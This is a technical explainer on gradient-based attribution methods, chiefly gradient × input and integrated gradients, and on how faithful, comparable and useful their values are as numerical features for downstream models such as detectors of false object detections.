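# How reliable gradient-based attributions are as numerical features

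## What attribution methods compute and how their numbers are used

An attribution method gives each input value of a neural network a number, its attribution, meant to measure how much that value contributed to one chosen output. For an image classifier, the input values are pixel values. People usually view attributions as a heat map, in which strong colours mark large attributions, but programs can also use the numbers directly. *XC* (Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki, 2022) turned an object detector's attributions into scores and used them to separate correct detections from mistaken ones without a human observer.

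A heat map can still help a viewer when its scale is wrong, but a scale error can change the result when a program compares an attribution with a threshold. The practical choice is often between gradient × input, which takes little computation, and integrated gradients (IG), which takes many times as much but has stronger mathematical guarantees. Both build on the plain gradient, which some systems use directly.

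### One output and three formulas

Here $f$ is the trained network and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is its input. The methods require $f$ to be differentiable almost everywhere, as networks made of the usual layers are. A classifier has one output per class, and an attribution concerns a single number, so the user has to pick one. It can be a class's logit, which is its raw score, or its probability, which the softmax function computes by exponentiating all the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let $f$ stand for either in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, while Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

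The choice changes the numbers. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the derivative of the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that computes its heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. The gradient of a probability compares the chosen class with the other classes, while the gradient of a logit concerns that class alone. The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, it is scaled by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A program that reads these gradients would receive values about 25 times smaller for the confident prediction, even if the logits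 were equally sensitive to the pixels in both cases.

Researchers disagree on whether to compute attributions from logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, including for integrated gradients, but not for Grad-CAM. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, while the Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities.

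Once the output is fixed, the plain gradient is its partial derivative with respect to each input value:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes per unit of change in $x_i$. Some papers call it saliency or backprop, and Captum, a software library for PyTorch, lists it as "Saliency" in its overview of methods, the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*.

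Gradient × input multiplies this rate by the value of the input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The product of the gradient and the feature value has the units of the output, so it could represent the feature's contribution. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the idea to linear models, where practitioners regularly inspect each coefficient multiplied by its feature value. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

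The same paper introduced integrated gradients. The method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

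In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps, typically between 20 and 300. With an all-zero baseline and a single step taken at the input itself, the formula becomes gradient × input. For each example, IG takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, while the plain gradient and gradient × input take only one of each in total.

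Two small models illustrate what the formulas return. The first is linear. The second uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$.

| Model and input | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | IG, baseline 0 | $f(x) - f(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ at $(2, 1)$ | $(3, -2)$ | $(6, -2)$ | $(6, -2)$ | 4 |
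| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a line doesn't change it, and gradient × input gives the same values as IG. Each method's values add up to 4, which is the output of 5 minus the constant term of 1 that is already present when both inputs are zero.

The second model, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, is saturated at $x = 2$, meaning that the output no longer responds to an input that helped produce it. The gradient there is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. IG averages the gradient over the whole line, including the first half, where the gradient is 1. The average is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

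IG satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus the sum that completeness requires. For gradient × input on the saturated model, the gap is $0 - 1 = -1$, so the attributions miss the entire change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when someone uses the network's score as a quantity, for example to estimate insurance premiums, and not only to find the top label. Because of completeness, they could state that for one molecule in a drug-screening model, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

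### From a map to a feature

*Expresso-AI* (2026), a study of video models for diagnosing depression, uses clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in three colour channels, which gives 602,112 attributions per clip. A downstream model (a second model or decision rule that takes attributions as input) will usually get a condensed version, and whoever condenses the attributions makes several choices that affect which information is kept.

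The colour channels are usually combined first. *Expresso-AI* adds the three values at each pixel, which keeps the total of the map intact. Wang and colleagues describe an older convention for the plain gradient, which takes the largest absolute value among the three. If a pixel's red, green and blue attributions are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, their sum is 0.2 and their largest absolute value is 0.5. If all three signs flip, the sum becomes −0.2 but the largest absolute value is still 0.5, so a downstream model given only the latter cannot tell evidence for the class from evidence against it. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), who worked with images of damaged barley grains, warn about this loss of sign in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found no consensus on how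 to combine the channels, tried ten rules, and reported the best one for each method and metric. A deployed system with one fixed rule may not match those results.

Dropping the sign of an attribution sometimes works better. In the backdoor benchmark, single-gradient methods consistently needed absolute values to do well, so its later experiments use absolute values for them. Those experiments keep the signs for methods that integrate gradients, because taking absolute values would break completeness.

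Gu and colleagues went further and reduced a whole map to one number per detected object. Their detector works on a bird's-eye grid that it computes from laser measurements, and each cell of the grid has many channels. At each cell they add up only the positive attributions, so that positive and negative channels cannot cancel. They discard any cell whose sum is below a threshold of 0.1, treating it as noise. They then divide the total inside the predicted box by the total over the whole grid:

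$$\text{share inside the box} = \frac{\text{sum of the remaining values inside the box}}{\text{sum of the remaining values over the whole grid}}.$$

A second version counts the surviving cells and ignores their values, which limits the influence of a few extreme cells outside the box. They also compute both versions from the negative attributions. Using the same threshold for different attribution methods is somewhat questionable, because an IG value of 0.1 is a tenth of a unit of output, while a plain gradient of 0.1 is a rate, so the cut-off applies to a different quantity in each case.

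Separating positive from negative attributions matters for any share of this kind, because they can cancel in the total. If the attributions inside a region sum to 3 and those outside sum to −2, the total is 1 and the share inside is 300%. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by keeping only the positive values. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) keeps both signs but treats them separately, and gives a high score when positive attributions concentrate inside an expert's mask and negative ones lie mostly outside it.

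Normalising is the step most likely to do unnoticed damage. Here are two inputs with four pixels each:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Input B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Either one, divided by its own total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

If these are IG values and the network's output at the baseline is zero, its output was 8 for A and 0.08 for B. Dividing each map by its own total makes the two maps identical, so no downstream model can recover the hundredfold difference from them. Computing the share of attribution inside a region also divides by the total. If the region consists of pixels 1 and 2, the share is 0.75 for both inputs.

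Tětková and colleagues note that giving each heat map its own colour scale makes weak and strong attributions look equally important. They instead divide all maps by the 99th percentile over the whole set, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. The same scaling can also be used for a downstream model if its builder computes the percentile once on training data and keeps it fixed. Losing the size of the attributions can be harmless, for example when it mostly repeats the network's confidence and the downstream model already has that confidence as a separate input.

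### Faithful numbers and useful numbers

A heat map made for a person needs to rank pixels plausibly, with the brightest where the viewer can make sense of them. Stretching the colour scale of one image does not change that ranking. Attributions used as features in a downstream model must be comparable across inputs, so that 0.3 means the same on one image as on the next. They must also be repeatable, since a feature that changes between runs on the same input adds noise to every decision. Finally, they must be related to the downstream model's target, which the attribution method does not have access to.

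Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions match what the network relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and points out that either can occur without the other. When attributions are fed to a downstream model, they can also have predictive usefulness, which is the degree to which they help that model with its task, whether or not they are faithful.

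In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which a number is useful but unfaithful. They examined L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first receives the full image of a handwritten digit and selects the pixels that supposedly matter, in this experiment only one. The second receives that pixel, with everything else masked, and predicts the digit. It was right 96% of the time, although a single pixel does not contain enough information to identify a digit. The first network had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, so that one position could stand for a 3 and another for a 7. The position is therefore an excellent feature for recognising digits, but it does not show which strokes identify them.

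Gradient methods do not learn their attributions through training, so they will not learn to encode the answer in them as L2X can in its selections. Their attributions can still reveal the network's output. When the output at the baseline is zero, completeness makes the sum of an IG map equal to the network's score. A downstream model that does well with that sum may only have recovered the score, so its success is not evidence that IG assigned the right amounts to individual pixels.

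### Detections and how to grade them

Object detection is a natural test of attributions as features. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Evaluators compare each box with boxes that human annotators drew, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10 by 10 boxes are offset sideways by half their width, they share an area of 50 and cover 150, so their IoU is one third. For three-dimensional boxes, IoU uses volume instead of area. A predicted box is a true positive if it matches an annotated object of its class with an IoU above a set threshold, often 0.5, and a false positive otherwise.

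A deployed system has no annotations, so it has to classify detections as true or false using other information, such as the confidence score or a summary of the attribution map. Setting a threshold on any such score turns it into a decision, and two common measures evaluate the score across all thresholds.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives above each threshold against the share of negatives above it. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks higher than a randomly chosen negative. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUPR, also written AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of positives among everything above a given threshold, and recall is the share of all positives above it.

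Suppose two true detections score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true detection scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one true and one false detection, so AUROC is 0.75. Going down the list from the highest score, precision is 1 at the first true detection and two thirds at the second. The average of these, 0.83, is the usual estimate of AUPR.

A random classifier's AUPR equals the share of positives in the data. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives the example of one positive for every ten negatives, where a random classifier gets 0.09. In Gu and colleagues' results on KITTI, a driving dataset, true detections made up 39.1% of the predicted cars and 7.1% of the predicted pedestrians. An AUPR of 0.2 would therefore be worse than random for cars but nearly three times the chance level for pedestrians. Treating false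 detections as the positive class also changes the chance level, from 0.232 to 0.768 over all object types.

Whether AUROC or AUPR is the better measure depends on which errors matter in use, not just on how rare positives are. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that correcting a misordered neighbouring pair improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPR more near the top. They reject the general rule, followed in many papers, that AUPR is preferable whenever positives are rare.

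Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change either measure. Dividing each map by its own total can change the order because it applies a different factor to each detection. For example, inputs A and B have 6 and 0.06 inside the region before the division but are tied at 0.75 after it.

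## What mathematics guarantees about the two methods' values

IG attributions add up to a known total for almost every network, while gradient × input attributions do so only for a restricted class of networks. A correct total does not guarantee that each pixel receives the right share of it, and a program that reads individual attributions depends on those shares.

### Why integrated gradients adds up

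To derive completeness, follow the output along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Write it as $\varphi(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. On the right, each term of the sum becomes the IG attribution of one input value, so

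$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The derivation requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line, which is slightly stronger than requiring it to exist almost everywhere in the input space. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on this line, so the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on it. Software still returns attributions, which are 0 and 1 if it computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, as PyTorch does. Their sum is correct, but the two inputs play the same role and should receive equal attributions. Ties like this can occur when a network applies max pooling to a uniform patch of an image.

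Sundararajan and colleagues want this property when someone uses the score as a quantity, as in their insurance example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that it gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign.

### The error of gradient × input

A network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within a region each ReLU is either on throughout or off throughout, so the output is a linear function with a constant term. For every point $z$ in the region that contains $x$,

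$$f(z) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, z_i + b(x),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the plain gradient and $b(x)$ is the local intercept. Setting $z = x$ and rearranging gives the sum of the gradient × input attributions:

$$\sum_i x_i\, g_i(x) = f(x) - b(x).$$

With a zero baseline, completeness requires the attributions to sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, so the completeness gap is $f(0) - b(x)$. $f(0)$ is the same for every input, but the intercept $b(x)$ changes from region to region, so subtracting a constant from all the sums will not make them satisfy completeness.

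In a network with one hidden layer and output $c + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, the local intercept at $x$ is $c$ plus the sum of $v_j b_j$ over the neurons that are on at $x$. The output at zero is $c$ plus the sum of the same terms over the neurons that are on at zero. A neuron that is on at both points adds the same amount to both values, so the gap between them comes entirely from neurons that are on at one point and off at the other.

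Here are three small models, all with a zero baseline:

| Model and input | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | IG | $f(x) - f(0)$ | Gap of gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$ | $(2, 3)$ | $(6, 6)$ | $(3, 3)$ | 6 | 6 |

The first row is the saturated model from earlier. Its local intercept above $x = 1$ is 1, which explains the gap of −1.

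For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ the error goes the other way. Above $x = 1$ the output is $x - 1$, so the intercept is −1, and at $x = 2$ gradient × input gives 2, twice the actual change from $x = 0$. The gradient is 0 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 1 over the second half, so its average is 0.5 and IG gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

The product $x_1 x_2$ is not piecewise linear, so the intercept formula does not apply. Its gradient at $(3, 2)$ is $(2, 3)$, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives 6 for both features. For IG, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ grows from 0 to 2 along the line and averages 1, and multiplying by $x_1 = 3$ gives 3. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ averages 1.5, and multiplying by $x_2 = 2$ also gives 3.

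In the second model, gradient × input can also change a downstream model's feature sharply when the network's output hardly moves. As $x$ moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the output and the IG attribution both rise from 0 to 0.01, while gradient × input jumps from 0 to 1.01. In a large network each neuron usually has a smaller effect, but there are many neurons, and any of them can cause a jump when it switches on or off.

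The gap is easy to compute because it requires only the attributions, the output and one stored value, the output at zero. A program could record it for every input to measure how far off the sums are. A gap of zero would not prove that gradient × input equals IG, since errors at different pixels can cancel.

### When the two methods agree

In the last row of the table, gradient × input gives exactly twice the IG values. A general rule explains the factor. A function $F$ is positively homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying the whole input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$:

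$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x).$$

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by any positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a^k$. For example, $x_1 x_2$ has degree 2, since doubling both inputs quadruples the product. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that for any homogeneous function of degree $k \geq 1$, integrated gradients (IG) from a zero baseline equals gradient × input divided by $k$.

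The proof starts by differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$. The left side gives $\alpha$ times the partial derivative at $\alpha x$, and the right side gives $\alpha^k$ times the partial derivative at $x$. Dividing by $\alpha$ leaves

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient anywhere on the line from zero is thus the gradient at the input times a known factor, and the IG integral reduces to

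$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The two methods give the same values when $k = 1$, which is the degree of ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying by a weight matrix preserves scaling. ReLU and leaky ReLU also preserve it, because a positive factor never changes the sign of their input. Average pooling preserves it because it is linear, and max pooling does because it selects the same entry before and after scaling. A bias term does not preserve scaling, because doubling $x$ in $ax + b$ doubles only the first term.

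In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking an image towards zero leaves every ReLU in the same state. The gradient is therefore constant between zero and the image, and its average along that line equals the gradient at the image. The output cannot level off along the line as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ does, because that saturation depends on the function's constants.

The equality holds for a logit but not in general for a probability, because the softmax function is not homogeneous. It also requires the baseline to be zero in the network's input. After the usual preprocessing, a zero input may represent an average colour instead of black.

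To see how much biases matter in practice, Hesse and colleagues trained three classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. They compared gradient × input with IG by taking the absolute difference at each input value, dividing it by the absolute IG value and averaging over the validation images. For the accuracy figures, a prediction is correct if the true class is among the network's top five.

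| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

A map of all zeros would differ from IG by exactly 100% on this measure, so gradient × input was hardly closer to IG on the standard VGG16 than a map of zeros would be. The measure exaggerates the disagreement because dividing by the IG value gives great weight to pixels where IG is close to zero. It cannot show how well the methods agree on the largest attributions. The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the IG integral numerically.

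Removing the biases lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. These networks were trained without biases from the start, and deleting the biases of a finished network could lower accuracy far more. The ResNet-50 in the experiment was also a variant without batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, which acts as a bias. Engineers with a standard ResNet-50, or a detector built on one, would have to replace these layers as well, so they may lose more than 1.4 points. Hesse and colleagues recommend first testing whether a given model can do without biases.

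In a bias-free network, halving an image's contrast by halving all input values also halves every logit and every attribution. Hesse and colleagues found that the accuracy of their bias-free AlexNet stayed the same as they reduced the contrast of the images, while that of the standard AlexNet fell sharply. In a downstream model, contrast would affect the result of applying a fixed threshold to the attributions, but not the share of attribution inside a box, because dividing by the total cancels the change in scale.

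### Narrower equivalences

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved that gradient × input and IG agree on linear models. Their result also covers occlusion, which sets one input value at a time to zero and records the drop in output, and two methods that pass the output score back through the network layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score at each layer in proportion to each neuron's contribution, and DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a reference input.

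Two of their equivalences extend beyond linear models. ε-LRP, a common form of LRP, equals gradient × input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, even if the network has biases. It equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline when the network has no biases and its nonlinearities map zero to zero. Together with the theorem of Hesse and colleagues, this means that all four methods give the same values in a bias-free ReLU network. Because ε-LRP and gradient × input are the same calculation on any ReLU network, their agreement there is not independent support for either.

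A trained network can also be close enough to linear for the methods to agree in practice. Ancona and colleagues saw this agreement in a very shallow classifier of film reviews, in which each word contributed almost independently of the others. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

### Why transformers do not qualify

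Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, do not meet the condition of Hesse and colleagues. Removing their biases would not be enough, because several other parts break it too:

- Layer normalisation rescales its input to a standard size. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, doubling the input leaves the result unchanged, so the degree is 0 instead of 1. The same is true of RMS normalisation, a simpler version.
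- Attention computes its weights with a softmax over products of two quantities. Scaling both makes the weights more extreme, which no fixed power of the scale can describe.
- GELU and SiLU, which often take the place of ReLU, are curved around zero and have no fixed degree.
- Position embeddings are constants that the network adds to its input, so they act like biases.

Residual connections preserve scaling in an ordinary bias-free network. In a transformer, however, they usually add an unnormalised signal of degree 1 to the output of a branch that begins with normalisation and so has degree 0, which leaves the sum with no single degree.

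Normalisation can make gradient × input attributions sum to zero whatever the output is. If $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$, differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ shows that the attributions sum to $k F(x)$, which is zero for a function of degree 0. The language model BERT normalises the sum of its embeddings before doing anything else, so gradient × input on that sum adds up to almost zero for every text and every output. IG remains complete in exact arithmetic, but nearly all of the change in output happens very close to the zero baseline, where a numerical approximation with few steps can miss it.

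### The total does not determine the shares

Completeness is a single equation, and infinitely many ways of dividing the change in output among the pixels satisfy it. For example, a method is complete if it assigns the whole change to the top left pixel, or if it gives every pixel an equal share.

Reasonable methods can also disagree. The derivation of completeness works for any path from the baseline to the input, not just the straight line. For $x_1 x_2$, suppose the path first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 3 and then raises $x_2$ from 0 to 2. The output stays at 0 while $x_1$ rises, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 6. If $x_2$ rises first, $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 0. The straight line gives each variable 3, which is also its average over the two orders, known as the Shapley value.

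IG and the Shapley value can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from zero, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so IG assigns it the full change of 1 and assigns $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because it averages over both orders of changing the inputs, and whichever input changes second gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

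Ancona and colleagues consider the requirement that, for any set of features, the attributions add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. No attributions can meet this requirement for $x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$. Setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 6, so the two attributions would each have to be 6 and also sum to 6. They prove that the methods they studied can meet the requirement for sets of every size only if the model is linear.

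In this example, gradient × input gives the correct effect of removing either input alone, while IG gives the correct total. The completeness gap of 6 is therefore not an error if the goal is to measure single removals. These effects are exact because the product is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed. But on the saturated model, gradient × input gets the single removal wrong too.

### Axioms that lead to integrated gradients

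The axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in addition to completeness do not narrow the choice to one method. They argued that a few basic axioms allow only methods that integrate the gradient along a path, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally (the symmetry axiom). Later work found counterexamples to both claims. Averages over several paths also satisfy the basic axioms. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values, so a path can leave the straight line in every other case.

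Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with different axioms. They proved that, for a broad class of networks that includes those with ReLUs and max pooling, IG is the only method that satisfies the five axioms below. The last column shows whether gradient × input satisfies each axiom, with the baseline subtracted from the input to make the comparison fair.

| Axiom | What it requires | Gradient × (input − baseline) |
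|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline | Fails |
| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions | Satisfies |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing the units of an input does not change the attributions | Satisfies |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving inputs from the baseline towards their values never lowers the output, no attribution is negative | Satisfies |
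| Proportionality | With a zero baseline, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, attributions are proportional to the inputs | Satisfies |

Only completeness on this list distinguishes the two methods. The requirement about units also shows why subtracting the baseline matters. A temperature of 20 °C is 68 °F, and a gradient of 1 per degree Celsius is 5/9 per degree Fahrenheit, so ordinary gradient × input gives 20 in Celsius and about 38 in Fahrenheit. Shifting pixel values during preprocessing changes the result in the same way.

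Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise IG by how it treats simple products. With a zero baseline, IG gives each input a share of the output proportional to the number of times it appears as a factor. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, where the output is $2^{101}$, IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each input half. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, IG divides the output of 6 equally because each input appears once. They prove that this rule, together with a continuity condition, determines IG for all analytic functions, meaning those that a power series describes around every point.

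Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attributions between a network's hidden layers, gives a different argument. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and its coordinate axes are largely arbitrary. The post argues that if we rotate the axes until one points along the vector, that coordinate should receive all the attribution. According to its proof sketch, only the straight path meets this requirement. The argument is weaker for images, because pixels are natural coordinates.

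These arguments are persuasive only to those who accept the axioms. One reader, commenting on the post, doubts that anyone needs completeness, and the reply is that values without any such limit can hardly be called attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural in its original setting, sharing costs among investors, and they think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

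### What an attribution cannot reveal about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive IG attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a zero attribution does not guarantee that the network ignores the feature. The same is true of any other method that is complete and linear. Linearity here only requires that, if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

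Four models with one input show the problem. Each is piecewise linear, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model below $x = 0.5$ | Model above $x = 0.5$ | Gradient × input at 1 | IG at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$ | $2 - x$ | −1 | 1 |
| $2x$ | $1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $9x - 4$ | $x$ | 1 | 5 |

When a model has a single input, completeness means that its IG attribution equals $f(1) - f(0)$. The first three models all get 1, even though near the input the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat. The first and last models are identical near the input but get 1 and 5. Gradient × input correctly distinguishes the first three here because it depends only on the slope at the input.

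The general theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline, or at least some of its values if it is a distribution, must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. In the table, for example, the baseline is 0 and a user might ask about inputs between 0.8 and 1.2. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition.

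Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. A user who wants to tell rising models from falling ones can therefore always meet one of each with the same attribution. Let sensitivity be a decision rule's worst-case chance of being right over the models of one kind, and specificity its worst-case chance over the other kind. Then

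$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1,$$

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is always enough to determine whether the output responds to a feature within some small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods have no such guarantee. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

The failures occur even in simple models, such as $f(x) = a x^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, IG from zero gives $a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 1, which happens in about 15% of draws. For a family of models like this one and baselines closer to the input, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

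The theorem assumes completeness and linearity, and it concerns what can be inferred from the resulting numbers. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more loosely, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a theorem closer to that summary, but it is about rankings. When features are strongly correlated, models that fit the data about equally well can rely on different features, and no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once.

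### Whether the theorems matter for features

A defender of IG can reply that these theorems test it for something it was never meant to measure. IG divides up the change in output from the baseline, which is different from how the output responds to small changes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a linear model of returns on two investments, $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000, but the next dollar should go to the second because it returns more per dollar. Both results are correct, and the defender would consider confusing them the user's mistake.

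The reply works for the four models in the last table, where IG correctly gives the change in output. It is less convincing once features interact. A natural question about a feature's contribution is how the output would change if the feature returned to its baseline value. The theorem does not cover this question, because the baseline is now inside the range of interest, but IG can still give a misleading answer. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0, but setting $x_2$ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Gradient × input also gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0, so a program that discards features with zero attribution would discard $x_2$ under either method.

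The theorems cover the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked whether a threshold on the attribution could predict which direction of change raised the output more or whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature.

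IG was close to random guessing in almost all cases, with either of two baselines. On tabular data, the plain gradient sometimes did much better. On images, every method tested was close to chance. The experiments did not include gradient × input and treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they do not show how well attributions summed over a region would do. They do make it hard to argue that training alone makes IG reliable for questions of this kind.

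Bias-free ReLU networks are an exception. In these networks, IG from a zero baseline equals gradient × input, so dividing an attribution by a nonzero input value gives the exact gradient. They are not rich enough for the theorem to apply, because their behaviour at the input determines their behaviour along the whole line from zero. For other networks, a user can test how the output responds to a feature by changing the feature and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, if a model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether it responds to changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

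The theorems are compatible with IG values being useful to a downstream model, for example in predicting whether a detection is false. They concern a user who has one attribution and must draw a conclusion that holds for every possible network. A downstream model receives attributions from one fixed network on many labelled examples, and it can learn any regular relation between those attributions and its target.

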